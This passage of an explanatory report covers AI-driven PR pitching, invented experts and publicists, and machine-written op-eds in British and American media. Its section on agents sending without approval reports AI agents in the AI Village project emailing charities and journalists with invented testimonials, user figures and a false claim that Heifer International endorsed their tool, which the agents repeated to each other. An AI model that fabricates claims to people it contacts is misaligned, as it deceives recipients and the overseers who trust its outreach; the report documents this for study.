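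Waugh nonetheless found Olivia Brown's stories in the Daily Mail, Nottingham World, Lancs Live and GB News. Kaszoni also showed screenshots of links on the Mirror, the Express and Yahoo News, although the full web addresses were not visible. Kaszoni says the system for generating ideas has earned clients hundreds of links in the mainstream press, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many emails went out. Cassidy blames publishers, who need articles quickly and no longer put up much resistance. He thinks minimal scrutiny would stop most of this material, and that such stories are harder to place in American media.

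### Learning from what was published

Once an outlet publishes a story, the system can use the result to choose the next story. Kaszoni says Olivia Brown learned from thousands of ideas that had earned links. But a collection of successes doesn't show what the failures looked like. If most of the successful ideas contained the word "expert", most of the unsuccessful ones may have too.

A better system would learn from both. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the 2026 study behind the large collection of releases and coverage described earlier, did this by training models to predict which releases would get into at least three outlets. It set the threshold at three because coverage by a single outlet often reflected automatic republication or one editor's taste.

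Each model's score was how often it ranked a press release that received news coverage above one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Information the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Checks that an ordinary program can carry out | 0.653 |
| Those checks and a set of written criteria | 0.681 |
| The same, with more criteria that software found in the data | 0.744 |
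| The full text of the release | 0.774 |

The models were tested on companies that were not in their training data, so they could not score well just by memorizing which ones were famous. A score of 0.774 is well above chance, but it is less useful to a publicist than it may sound, because only about 3.6% of the releases in the data reached three outlets. If the scores of the releases that did and did not reach three outlets followed bell curves of equal width, choosing the top-scoring 11% would raise the success rate to about 13%.

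Who sent a release mattered at least as much as what it contained, so an unknown company that buys pitching software will still be at a disadvantage. On the easier question of whether any outlet would cover a release, a company's record with its other releases scored 0.673 on its own. The release's subject scored 0.610, with coverage ranging from 5% of beauty releases to 59% of government ones. A model that read the text of releases from unfamiliar companies scored only 0.584.

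The researchers also found that a system can draw the wrong conclusions from published pages. Some financial outlets seemed to prefer releases full of percentages, but several of them relied heavily on automated pages or outside contributors, and at one the non-editorial share was 88%. When the researchers kept only coverage they trusted, the density of numbers had no predictive value. A pitching system that counts every published link as a success would learn which releases get republished automatically, and might become very good at producing them.

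Newsrooms can use the same technique. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) describes a model that predicts which local policy items the San Francisco Chronicle will cover, to help reporters find stories in council papers. Expert journalists tested its choices, and it scored 68% on a measure that penalises both missed stories and false alarms. The 17 outlets in the press release study were mostly large and American, so neither project shows how well software could predict what a British tabloid site will do with a list of heating tips.

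### Agents that send without approval

Users of Olivia Brown press a button to send stories, and Kaszoni says they should check each one first. Agents in a project called AI Village sent emails without human approval. Sage, the non-profit that runs the project, gives AI models their own computers, internet access and a group chat, according to Willison, a programmer who criticised the emails.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

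One goal was to reduce global poverty. An agent built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the group set out to promote it. Heifer International was the only charity that replied, and it turned them down. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The others repeated this, and after dozens of emails the claim was that Heifer was using the tool around the world. The agent that made this claim had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its notes.

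For the second goal, the agents made a daily puzzle game and pitched it to journalists and podcast hosts. This time no colleague had given them a misleading message to repeat. One agent claimed from the start to have followed a video channel "for years". Others were accurate for the first five or ten emails, then began inventing testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game in class. A person who approved the first few emails and let the rest go out unchecked would have missed most of the errors.

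GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Sage has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

Agents that reach real addresses may still get no answer. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, describes an agent called Winnie that applied for freelance work at his publication and offered to interview people for case studies. It reported sending 113 emails to 63 organisations, but it received only one reply, from Pachal himself, and got no interviews. The agent is a poor source for its own record, though inventing a failure would do little to help it get work.

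### What a campaign costs

Automated pitching can pay even when almost every email fails. A sender breaks even when:

placements needed = cost of the campaign ÷ value of one placement

Suppose £250 buys a month in which the software sends 10,000 emails, and each published article is worth £200 to the client. Both the number of emails and the £200 are assumptions. The sender needs 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25 articles a month to cover the cost, or one for every 8,000 emails.

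Suppose the user follows Kaszoni's advice and spends two hours per release getting a real quote and checking the facts. If each release goes to 500 journalists, 10,000 emails means 20 releases, so the extra work takes 40 hours and adds £800 at £20 an hour. A publicist who spent ten minutes on each email would need more than 1,600 hours, which would cost more than £32,000 at the same rate.

| Way of working | Cost of 10,000 emails | Placements needed | Emails per placement |
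|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no checking | £250 | 1.25 | 8,000 |
| Software, two hours' checking per release | £1,050 | 5.25 | about 1,900 |
| Publicist writes each email | about £33,300 | 167 | 60 |

A publicist who writes by hand has to choose recipients carefully because one in 60 must say yes, but with software the choice hardly matters. In this example, checking every story costs more than three times as much as the subscription, so a user might ignore advice to do it.

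Cheaper models will make this worse. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A subscription's price also covers contact data, support and profit, so it won't fall that fast. But if it fell to £25, a campaign without checks would cost £25, while one with checks would still cost £825. The careful user in this example now pays about four times as much as the careless one, and would then pay 33 times as much.

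The emails take up journalists' time, which the sender never sees. If each of the 10,000 emails takes five seconds to recognise and delete, journalists together spend almost 14 hours on a campaign that needs one or two articles to pay for itself.

The arithmetic leaves out reputation. An agency that expects to pitch the same editors in five years loses future opportunities when they block it. Cassidy says that agencies working on an industrial scale "are poisoning the very well that they drink from". But each agency keeps all of its own gain, while all publicists share the loss of trust. Agencies that keep changing their addresses presumably worry less about reputation.

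### What journalists say about AI pitches

In Cision's 2026 survey, 53% of journalists opposed AI-generated pitches or releases, 25% were neutral and 21% were in favour. Abramo (2026) reports in *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* that journalists' complaints included marketing language, unsourced information and irrelevance. Journalists are not hostile to AI in general, since only 21% said they don't use it, down from 33% a year earlier.

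In another survey, by the agency Global Results Communications, 43% of respondents had negative views of AI pitches, according to *AI-written pitches are hurting PR and media is saying it out loud*, by Johnson, a PR executive. Johnson also collected comments from reporters. Diane Brady of Fortune reported a fivefold increase in AI-generated pitches over the past year, and Mike Isaac of the New York Times wrote that he puts them straight in the bin.

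Journalists seem to dislike the sameness of AI-written press releases as much as the fact that AI wrote them. In *How AI Is Changing the Journalist–PR Relationship with Rosie Taylor*, a podcast from the marketing agency Propellernet, the journalist Rosie Taylor says that a release written by a language model looks good to the publicist who asked for it. But a journalist who gets a hundred a day, she says, finds that they all look alike and can easily ignore them all.

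These opinions concern only the pitches that journalists recognise as machine-written. Brady can't count the AI pitches she took for human ones, and a reporter who says she deletes AI pitches may have used a well-edited one without knowing. The surveys also don't compare AI pitches with human ones, which journalists often dislike too. In Muck Rack's survey of 897 journalists, 88% said they delete irrelevant pitches, whether a person or an AI wrote them, according to MediaPost. PR Daily's *Journalists want your help, but say most pitches miss the mark* reports that about half of the respondents said between 1% and 10% of their published stories had begun with a pitch, and 14% said none had.

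A publicist who discloses using AI may be trusted less than one who hides it, at least until somebody finds out. Pachal cites 13 experiments at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they added that a human had reviewed the work.

### Small organisations without a publicist

Cheaper pitching could help a village charity or a two-person company that can't pay an agency every month and may never have written a press release. CMOtech UK, a technology news site, describes an app that a publicist created for small businesses. The user types in a few details, and the app writes a release and builds a list of suitable journalists. JustReachOut makes a similar offer in *Get Big Press Mentions For Your Brand Faster Than Ever*, telling customers they can do their own PR and "save thousands".

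Prices have come down. Axios reported in 2023 that one company's AI pitching tool came as part of a package that cost $9,000 a year. That is more than twice what Olivia Brown costs now, although the packages differ. Small organisations also seem willing to use language models. In the job advertisements that Liang and colleagues studied, small firms founded after 2015 used them most.

The benefit is clearest in the writing. A charity with real news and a badly written announcement can now produce a clear one in minutes, which helps an editor at a small paper as much as it helps the charity. Bulk sending helps much less, because a local group seldom has news that would interest 500 journalists. Friends of Norfolk Dialect needed only 13 addresses, which a volunteer could collect in an afternoon.

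Large companies can buy the same tools, and the number of stories a newsroom can run does not grow with the number of pitches. If journalists respond to the extra pitches by relying on people they know, newcomers will lose most. Julie Hyman of Yahoo Finance told Johnson that she gets hundreds of emails a day and replies most consistently to people she already has a relationship with. According to Mendel's *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge* (2026), at least one technology reporter is considering letting an AI agent read every pitch. A small charity's first email would then have to get past the agent before a journalist saw it.

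## Invented experts and invented publicists

Journalists who ask for experts through a source-request service are usually in a hurry, so a company that can supply a suitable one within the hour is much more likely to get coverage than one that sends an unsolicited pitch. Some companies have put forward experts who do not exist, and at least one British agency also invented the publicists who signed its emails.

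### From the request to the printed quote

On ResponseSource, a British service, a reporter fills in a form saying what they need. The form requires a deadline, and ResponseSource's *About the form* recommends choosing no more than three subject categories. The service then emails the request to publicists who follow those categories. It has 25 categories, including "health" and "business and finance", according to *Journalist Enquiry Service* by Vuelio, which owns ResponseSource. Reporters send requests for free and publicists pay to receive them, an arrangement ResponseSource has described as the only way such a business can work.

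Publicists reply by email, often with a comment ready to print. The reporter chooses a comment, pastes it into the article and credits it to, say, "Jane Smith, a dermatologist at Clearwell Skincare". The article may also link the company's name to its website.

ResponseSource's *Acceptable Use* policy lets only genuine journalists send requests and only genuine publicists receive them. In 2025 the company told Press Gazette that it ran background checks on organisations when they signed up and that moderators verified every request. As described, those checks cover the reporter and the paying company but not the expert, and nobody has to speak to the expert at any stage. A real skincare company would pass the checks and could then put forward a dermatologist it had made up.

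That leaves checking to the reporter, who can sometimes find the truth in minutes. George Driscoll, a PR manager at the money-transfer company Remitly, used a request service to find comments on food trends and got a good one from a pastry chef with a recipe blog. He could find little trace of her on social media, so he saved her phone number and looked at its WhatsApp picture, which showed a man. A reverse image search identified him as someone who worked on the blog's search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of raising a website's position in search results.

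A reporter on deadline has little reason to look for such a problem. Alex Cassidy, the head of NeoMam, who criticised Olivia Brown's contact list, says in Waugh and Ponsford's *Faces of fakery* (2026) that "the fastest PR wins, not necessarily the most credible". Laura Purkess of the Sun told Press Gazette about a publicist with no surname or agency name who often sends three or more finished comments, on virtually any subject, in under an hour.

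Other replies are too poor to fool anyone. The journalist Joni Sweet once asked for medical doctors to interview for a health story and heard from SEO specialists and lawn-care professionals.

### What a quote is worth

Invented experts mostly exist to earn links. A link from a newspaper can raise the client's search ranking, as it does for Olivia Brown's customers, and even a mention of the brand has some value. Few newspapers would run a story about a sex toy shop, but a psychologist who works for one can comment on subjects as different as bereavement and dogs. Ponsford's *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards* (2026) reports that sex shops, vape shops and casino sites are among the businesses using dubious agencies.

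Answering journalists' requests also takes little work now. *PR agency sells AI tool which sends out automated expert comment* (Waugh, 2025) describes a demonstration of Synapse that Press Gazette tried while posing as a buyer. The Lithuanian agency Wellstone PR was selling the tool for $2,500. Synapse reads a journalist's request, researches the subject and drafts two replies for a person to choose between. Wellstone claimed that one person could manage about 20 replies an hour and that journalists accepted 7–8% of them. At those rates, someone working two hours a day would place about three quotes a day, or 60 in a month of 20 working days.

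Those figures come from Wellstone, the seller, which had not yet sold a copy. But even a tenth of the claimed success rate would mean about one accepted reply in 130, a better rate than most senders of unsolicited bulk email could expect.

People fooled these services long before language models could write the answers. In the early 2010s, a prankster used Help a Reporter Out (HARO), an American service, to appear as an expert on obscure subjects in outlets including the New York Times and CBS, according to Futurism. He had to come up with the answers himself, which limited how many he could send.

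### Barbara Santini

For several years, British journalists regularly quoted Barbara Santini, described as a London psychologist. She commented on friendship in old age, astral projection and how often to change a pillow, in outlets including the Guardian, the Telegraph, Vogue and the BBC. In April 2025, Press Gazette published an investigation into her identity.

She appeared online mainly on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy company, and on sites selling vapes and CBD products. She said she had an Oxford degree. Reporters could find no LinkedIn or social media profile for her, and she was not on the UK's professional registers of psychologists. Her address was a serviced office. She told them by email that she was "unable to take calls" and did not answer when they asked for proof of her qualifications.

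The reporters then contacted Peaches and Screams. Someone calling herself Barbara Santini messaged Press Gazette's editor, Dominic Ponsford, on WhatsApp and said her credentials were "a matter of record". She threatened to sue for defamation if he published. Ponsford had heard nothing from her lawyers by the time the article appeared.

No single piece of this evidence is conclusive. Anyone in Britain can use the title "psychologist", because the law protects only more specific titles such as "clinical psychologist", and many people avoid social media. But a real psychologist could have settled the matter with a degree certificate or a short video call, and this one threatened to sue instead. Press Gazette at first took no position on whether she was real, but by 2026 Ponsford was stating outright that she does not exist. Somebody was writing her messages, though, and the evidence doesn't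 show how much of her commentary came from a language model.

Journalists who had quoted Santini said they had reached her through ResponseSource. She had also opened an account on Qwoted, an American rival, which soon disabled it because of doubts about her credentials and the location of whoever was using it.

Journalists continued to quote invented experts after she was exposed. In September 2026, Qwoted removed Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, after finding that her details were false. She had appeared more than 30 times in recent months, in outlets including Forbes, Glamour and Tom's Guide, according to Waugh's *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (2026). Waugh found no sign of her practice, and her profiles all led back to a company selling paint-by-numbers kits.

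### How many there are

In January 2026, Press Gazette named more than 50 apparently invented experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. The list, *Named* (Waugh, 2026), leaves out real people who lack the knowledge they claim. Britain's two main public relations bodies responded with a joint letter, published by the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR, 2026), urging journalists to verify their sources.

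A few companies probably account for much of that total. *Dubious experts deployed by MyJobQuote published more than 600 times* (Waugh, 2025) describes a website for finding tradespeople that had supplied at least 15 doubtful experts over four years. One of them, a gardener called Fiona Jenkins, appeared 172 times. She claimed a 25-year career, but Waugh could find no photograph of her in a garden and no way to hire her. MyJobQuote did not respond to his repeated requests to verify its experts. If most of their more than 600 appearances count towards the January total, MyJobQuote supplied over half of it.

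Those four years began about a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Waugh first saw invented experts as an AI problem, but he told NeoMam that he had come to blame newsrooms for much of it, because they run such material uncritically and expect junior journalists to produce ten stories a day.

*Faces of fakery*, by Waugh and Ponsford, comes closer than a list of known fakes to measuring how often quoted experts are fake. With help from NeoMam, they took 50 articles each from the Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. The articles came from late 2024 and 2025 and contained phrases such as "expert warns". Of the 250 articles, 24 (just under 10%) relied on an expert who did not exist, could not be traced online or was not named. One was an anonymous "pilot" in the Mirror who explained the best time to book a flight. That article came from a firm promoting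 a travel website.

This rate does not represent the British press as a whole. Waugh and Ponsford chose those five titles because earlier investigations had caught them publishing doubtful material, and "expert warns" is the sort of phrase publicists use. Reach, which owns three of the papers, said that many of the examples predated its stricter rules.

The researchers could also get individual cases wrong. They initially questioned a commentator for a dating website, partly because her picture in one newspaper was of a porn actress. The company said it had not supplied the picture and that she had 14 years' experience in the industry, and Press Gazette took her off its list.

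NeoMam's own study gives a much higher figure, with 33% of the experts in publicist-led tabloid articles untraceable. Its staff searched for each expert on the website of the company the expert represented, then on trade and review sites, and then on social media. They also counted an expert as untraceable if they found the person but no evidence of the claimed expertise. A digital marketer posing as a gardening expert would therefore count towards NeoMam's 33%, but not towards Press Gazette's 24 articles.

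The two studies seem to use many or all of the same articles. If NeoMam also had 250 articles with one expert in each, its 33% would be about 83 people. Press Gazette would then not have counted about 60 of them, most likely because they were real but unqualified.

| Section of the paper | Experts NeoMam could not verify |
|---|---|
| Home and gardening | 46% |
| Travel | 35% |
| Finance | 15% |

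These percentages could rest on small numbers, since a few hundred articles were divided among several sections. The home and gardening figure may also be inflated, because a good plumber can get all his work by word of mouth and have no LinkedIn page. NeoMam acknowledges that failing to find someone doesn't prove they don't exist.

NeoMam is a PR agency that campaigns against deceptive practices, but it also competes with firms that use them, so it gains if clients and editors come to distrust cheap expert comment. Its method is at least simple enough for others to repeat. Press Gazette's narrower count gives a firmer estimate of how many experts are invented, as opposed to unqualified or hard to find.

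Request services see many attempts that never reach a newspaper. Qwoted deals with more than 15 violations a day and bars another 50 clients a day from signing up, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). Pressflow, a smaller service, got 37 new sign-ups within a couple of hours after someone shared a link to it on X, including one from a nutritionist whose picture showed her standing behind what looked like a three-foot banana. It had to reject 25 of the 37.

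An invented expert may come from the publisher rather than a publicist, so a fake name in an article doesn't by itself show that a company planted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted several nonexistent EFF staff members within two months. The EFF links such quotes to publishers that use AI to generate news cheaply.

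### Invented people, unqualified people and machine-written quotes

News reports often use "fake expert" for a person who does not exist, a real person without the claimed expertise, or a real expert whose quote a language model wrote. These three cases cause different harms and need different checks to catch them.

An invented expert has no experience to base advice on. MyJobQuote's pest controller, Robert Collins, appeared 59 times. He recommended essential oils as one of the safest and most effective natural ways to get rid of rats. The British Pest Control Association had no record of him in the profession, and its technical manager, Niall Gallagher, told Waugh that essential oils don't work on rats. A household that relies on them gives the rats time to breed, which leads to more damage and makes them harder for a pest controller to remove. Waugh says other MyJobQuote experts gave advice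 on gas safety, where mistakes can be fatal.

Financial advice has the same weakness. James Allen of Billpin appeared dozens of times as a finance expert in outlets including CBS News and Business Insider. Qwoted banned him for repeatedly submitting AI-generated material and failing its verification process, and America's Financial Educators Council questioned his claimed qualifications. He did not reply when Waugh asked him to show that he existed. Billpin's website is now blank, so a reader who lost money by following his advice would have nobody to complain to.

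Some companies defend using made-up names. Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely quoted travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was not a real person, but told Waugh and Ponsford that she represented the combined experience of its staff, who reviewed everything published under her name. That could be reasonable on a company blog if readers know about it, but in a newspaper, "Jessie Chambers recommends" suggests that one traveller has formed a view from her own trips. The company could have avoided the problem by naming the employee who gave the advice.

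Real people who lack the expertise they claim can be harder to catch than invented experts, because they can answer the phone and appear on video. Several British publications quoted a "gut health expert" on what to drink at breakfast and when to see a doctor about bowel movements. The person seemed to be a businessperson with an online shop, whose LinkedIn profile listed change management and healthcare management. Press Gazette asked for evidence of qualifications and got no reply. In the same investigation, it found the chief executive of a coupon website giving personal finance advice and a carpet company's e-commerce expert giving advice on pests.

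For these people, the qualification is the useful thing to check, and some qualifications are easier to check than others. In 2023, Byline Times looked for Charlotte Cremers, a supposed London GP who offered journalists comments in exchange for links to Peaches and Screams, and could not find her on the medical register. According to Press Gazette, a Sun article on why someone might be turning blue still quoted her two years later. Blue skin can mean that a person isn't getting enough oxygen, so someone could easily be reading that article in an emergency. A reporter can look up a doctor in a couple of minutes, but anyone can call themselves a "gut health expert", and there is no register to check.

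The harm from a machine-written quote by a real expert depends mostly on whether the expert read it properly, as it does when a publicist drafts the quote. Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, says reporters have told him they don't mind a real expert using a chatbot for comments.

Often the expert contributes much less. Shelby Bridges, Qwoted's head of user experience, describes business owners who have an assistant answer journalists' questions from their accounts. The assistant, who knows nothing about the subjects, puts the questions to ChatGPT. The owner really does run the company and would pass any identity check, but the opinion in the newspaper comes from ChatGPT.

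In Waugh's account, Synapse gave a finance expert convincing comments on bereavement and made up anecdotes linking the expert to the subject. An expert who approves a made-up anecdote is lying to the reporter. If the expert never saw it, someone else is lying under their name. The reporter also gains little, since a chatbot could have supplied the same general advice directly.

The services have not drawn a clear line on AI-written pitches. When Featured bought HARO, it told TechBullion that it would ban experts who relied on AI-generated pitches. Featured now sells an "AI co-pilot" that drafts responses to journalists' requests. The ban and the co-pilot are compatible if customers rewrite the drafts, but Featured can't easily tell whether they did.

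### The publicists at Movchan Agency

The publicist who sends the quote may be invented too. In July 2026, a reporter at the technology site Futurism received an email from June Barton of VectorGuideHQ, offering an account on the self-improvement app RiseGuide and a call with its founder. Barton wrote again when she got no reply.

*A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how the reporter traced an email sender named Barton. She opened Barton's profile picture in a new tab and saw a watermark that wasn't visible in the small version in her inbox. The watermark was from a website that generates faces of people who don't exist. She then looked up the domain in Barton's email address, and it redirected to the website of Movchan Agency, a British PR firm.

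The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 names used in emails to reporters were invented. RiseGuide was a real client, but its founder, Oleksandr Matsiuk, said he had not known about the practice. Joi AI, a company that sells AI-generated romantic partners, had not known either, and its representative called the practice contrary to the brand's "values and standards", according to PRSA. A pitch from one of the invented publicists had reportedly led to a New York Post story about Joi AI.

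Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* quotes Movchan's explanation that Gmail had begun to treat the agency's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, as untrustworthy. Email providers use a domain's record to decide whether its messages are spam. While it repaired that record, the agency bought "pre-warmed" domains, which a vendor had already used to send email to build a good record. She said the domains came with names and pictures, and that the agency was using them only temporarily.

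This explains the new addresses, but not why the agency's staff didn't put their own names on the emails. The timing is also doubtful. Movchan said the trouble began "a few months ago", but the freelance journalist Ellen Chang found dozens of the agency's pitches in her inbox, including one from the previous October. That pitch proposed a meeting in Los Angeles with a founder who was attending a conference in Las Vegas.

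The journalist who wrote Tech.eu's article had received legitimate pitches from the same agency for years, and several had led to interviews. The clients and their products were real, and a person could have written all the Barton emails, but the agency deceived reporters about who was sending them. A reader of an article based on such a pitch is harmed less than someone who takes health advice from an invented doctor, but the reporter cannot hold anyone responsible for a false claim. A reporter who blocks June Barton may also hear from the same agency the next day under another name.

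Salespeople had used similar methods earlier. *This salesperson does not exist*, published in 2022, describes companies looking for customers through invented people with plausible careers and computer-generated faces, sometimes run by paid contractors. The paper traces the methods to covert political campaigns on social media. Dimitri Masin's company, Gradient Labs, was another Movchan client that did not know about the false names. He told Tech.eu that about 70% of the unsolicited email he receives now comes from fake identities. That figure is a guess about his own inbox, and much of the email is probably sales email rather than press pitches.

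## Opinion pieces and freelance articles written by machine

Language models now write some opinion pieces and freelance articles, both for real people who sign them and under the names of freelancers who may not exist. The person who signs an op-ed gets the whole article, whereas an invented expert usually gets a sentence or two in someone else's. An op-ed also involves no reporter who would question the signer or call someone who disagrees.

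### How an op-ed reaches print

Ghostwriters write many of the op-eds signed by politicians, executives and heads of charities. According to Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), a staff member or outside consultant usually talks to the person who will sign, writes the piece and gets that person's approval. PR firms do some of this work, and nobody has to disclose it, according to Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026). An opinion editor then decides whether to run the article and usually edits it lightly.

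A language model can now do most of a ghostwriter's drafting. David Johnson-Igra ghostwrote for technology executives until April 2025, when all his clients dropped him within a few weeks. Lazzaro (2026), in *After AI stole his clients, one Big Tech ghostwriter is using AI*, describes the service Johnson-Igra now sells. For each executive, he collects past interviews and articles, figures on how well those articles did, and notes on what the executive wants to say. When the executive needs a new piece, his system finds everything they have said on the subject, a model writes the first draft, and Johnson-Igra edits it.

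Much of what he produces is for LinkedIn and company blogs, but the same system could draft an op-ed without anyone talking to the client first. The named author still has to approve the text, and someone has to persuade an editor to take it, although pitching software can help with that.

### An audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that about 9% of American newspaper articles are at least partly AI-written. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels an article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed.

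Few of those flags are likely to be mistakes. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, and at that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but they cite an independent test that also found a low false positive rate.

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. The gap narrows if each paper counts equally, with averages of 5.0% at the 24 large papers and 8.5% at the smaller ones. The median small paper had a rate of only 2.9%, so a minority of small papers use AI heavily, while many use little or none. Ownership may explain part of this variation, since the rate was above 15% at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst's.

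Russell and colleagues also looked for repeated articles. The Associated Press was the most common source of these. Pangram classed 3.1% of exact duplicates as AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of near-copies. The higher rate among near-copies is consistent with some newsrooms using models to reword shared copy, as Reach does in Britain.

For opinion writing, they turned to three national papers. Over the same summer, opinion pieces there were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-written text:

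| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

In a larger collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from the same papers, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Pangram labelled most of the flagged pieces as mixed. It rarely flagged veteran columnists, and most of the 219 authors with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors rather than full-time journalists. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. The researchers suggest that guest writers lack a newsroom's support and editorial routines. Many politicians and executives also have communications staff, who may be the ones using the model.

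Readers rarely learn that AI was used. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 news articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. The errors included invented quotes and wrong statistics. A newspaper's article about its own history said the paper was printed five days a week, when it is printed twice a week. These rates may not apply to op-eds, because the comparison left out mixed articles and most flagged op-eds were mixed.

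The part of the audit most relevant to public relations is its analysis of quotes. The researchers tested the longer quotes in 30,462 articles, and Pangram flagged at least one quote in 1,376 of them. In 973 of those, it classed the article around the quote as human-written. In one, from the Calexico Chronicle in California, a school official called a grant for shade and greenery "an important step forward". The researchers think somebody probably supplied that quote to the reporter, who may not have known that a model wrote it. Press releases often contain such quotes. Detectors are less reliable on short passages, so some of the 973 are probably errors.

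### Newer counts

In August 2026, Semafor ran a month of guest columns from the same three national papers through Pangram. Of the 310 columns, Pangram labelled 10 as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, a combined 16% (Albergotti, 2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*).

AI use by guest writers has probably grown, but the increase from 4.56% a year earlier overstates the growth. The earlier figure included veteran columnists, whom Pangram hardly ever flagged. If columnists had written half of the pieces it covered, the rate among the other writers would already have been about 9%.

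The newspapers' rules did not keep out AI-written guest pieces. The New York Times prohibits AI in drafting guest essays, yet the AI detector Pangram flagged 12 of its guest pieces. It flagged 17 at the Washington Post, which requires guest writers to confirm that they did not create or alter their submission with AI. Some of those writers may have answered falsely, and others may have thought the rule did not cover using AI for a final polish.

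Fewer researchers have looked at opinion pages outside the national press. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 16,800 opinion articles from 25 American, British and Canadian outlets, and counted one as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. At local outlets, the share of fully AI-written pieces rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release, but from a share that was close to zero and probably consisted mostly of false positives. They also found that the first 40% of an AI-written piece was the most likely to come from a model and the last 20% the least likely. They infer that writers use a model to get started and then write more of the conclusion themselves.

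Heavy use may not be universal. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) applied a different detector to news from three Turkish newspapers and classed between 96.4% and 98.7% of it as human-written. The two countries are hard to compare because the detectors differ.

### What a detector's label leaves out

On 24 August 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market. Pangram rated it 100% AI. Druckenmiller readily confirmed using AI, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

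Other guest writers had used AI in different ways. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann and the Australian academic Cath Ellis. Albergotti describes Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College.

| Writer and outlet | Pangram's rating | What the model reportedly did | The outlet's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal | 100% AI | Helped him write the piece | Defended the article |
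| Hausmann, Financial Times | 79% AI | Shortened a longer draft | Added a note that this broke its rules |
| Schnell, Washington Post | 100% AI | Refined a few arguments and checked grammar | Cited its policy without discussing the article |
| Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald | None reported | Produced early drafts from 40,000 words of her own material | Removed the article |

Schnell and Druckenmiller both got a score of 100%, although Schnell says he used a model for little more than a final edit. He also cites evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. If his account is right, the score is a poor measure of how much of the thinking came from a model.

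These writers explained what they did, whereas the audit relied on the published text alone for most articles. A flagged op-ed in a senator's name could have come from the senator, an aide, a lobbyist's PR firm or an editor who used a model to shorten it. The label doesn't show whether the senator agreed with every line or even read the piece. An op-ed labeled human-written could also be a publicist's work. Albergotti acknowledges that some of the 260 unflagged columns may have come from "the brains of an underling".

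### Margaux Blanchard

In August 2025, Jacob Furedi, editor of the reportage publication Dispatch, received a pitch from a freelancer named Margaux Blanchard about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where people supposedly trained to investigate deaths. Furedi thought ChatGPT had written the email, but otherwise it was the perfect pitch for Dispatch.

Furedi could find nothing online about Gravemont, a town that does not exist, and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard mentioned a retired pathologist, former trainees and public records requests. When Furedi asked to see the records requests, Blanchard ignored the question and offered to spend five to seven days in the town for £500.

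Furedi alerted Press Gazette. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, reports that at least six other publications had already run Blanchard's work. Wired published a feature about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft. Business Insider ran two personal essays, one about having a first child at 45. Index on Censorship, a magazine about free expression, published an article on journalists in Guatemala. Most of the articles included quotes from named people whom Press Gazette could not trace.

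Each published article made the next pitch more convincing. Blanchard sent Furedi a piece from the news site SFGate as a sample of earlier work. Mashable and Fast Company had never dealt with Blanchard, but they followed up the Wired feature and carried the story to their readers.

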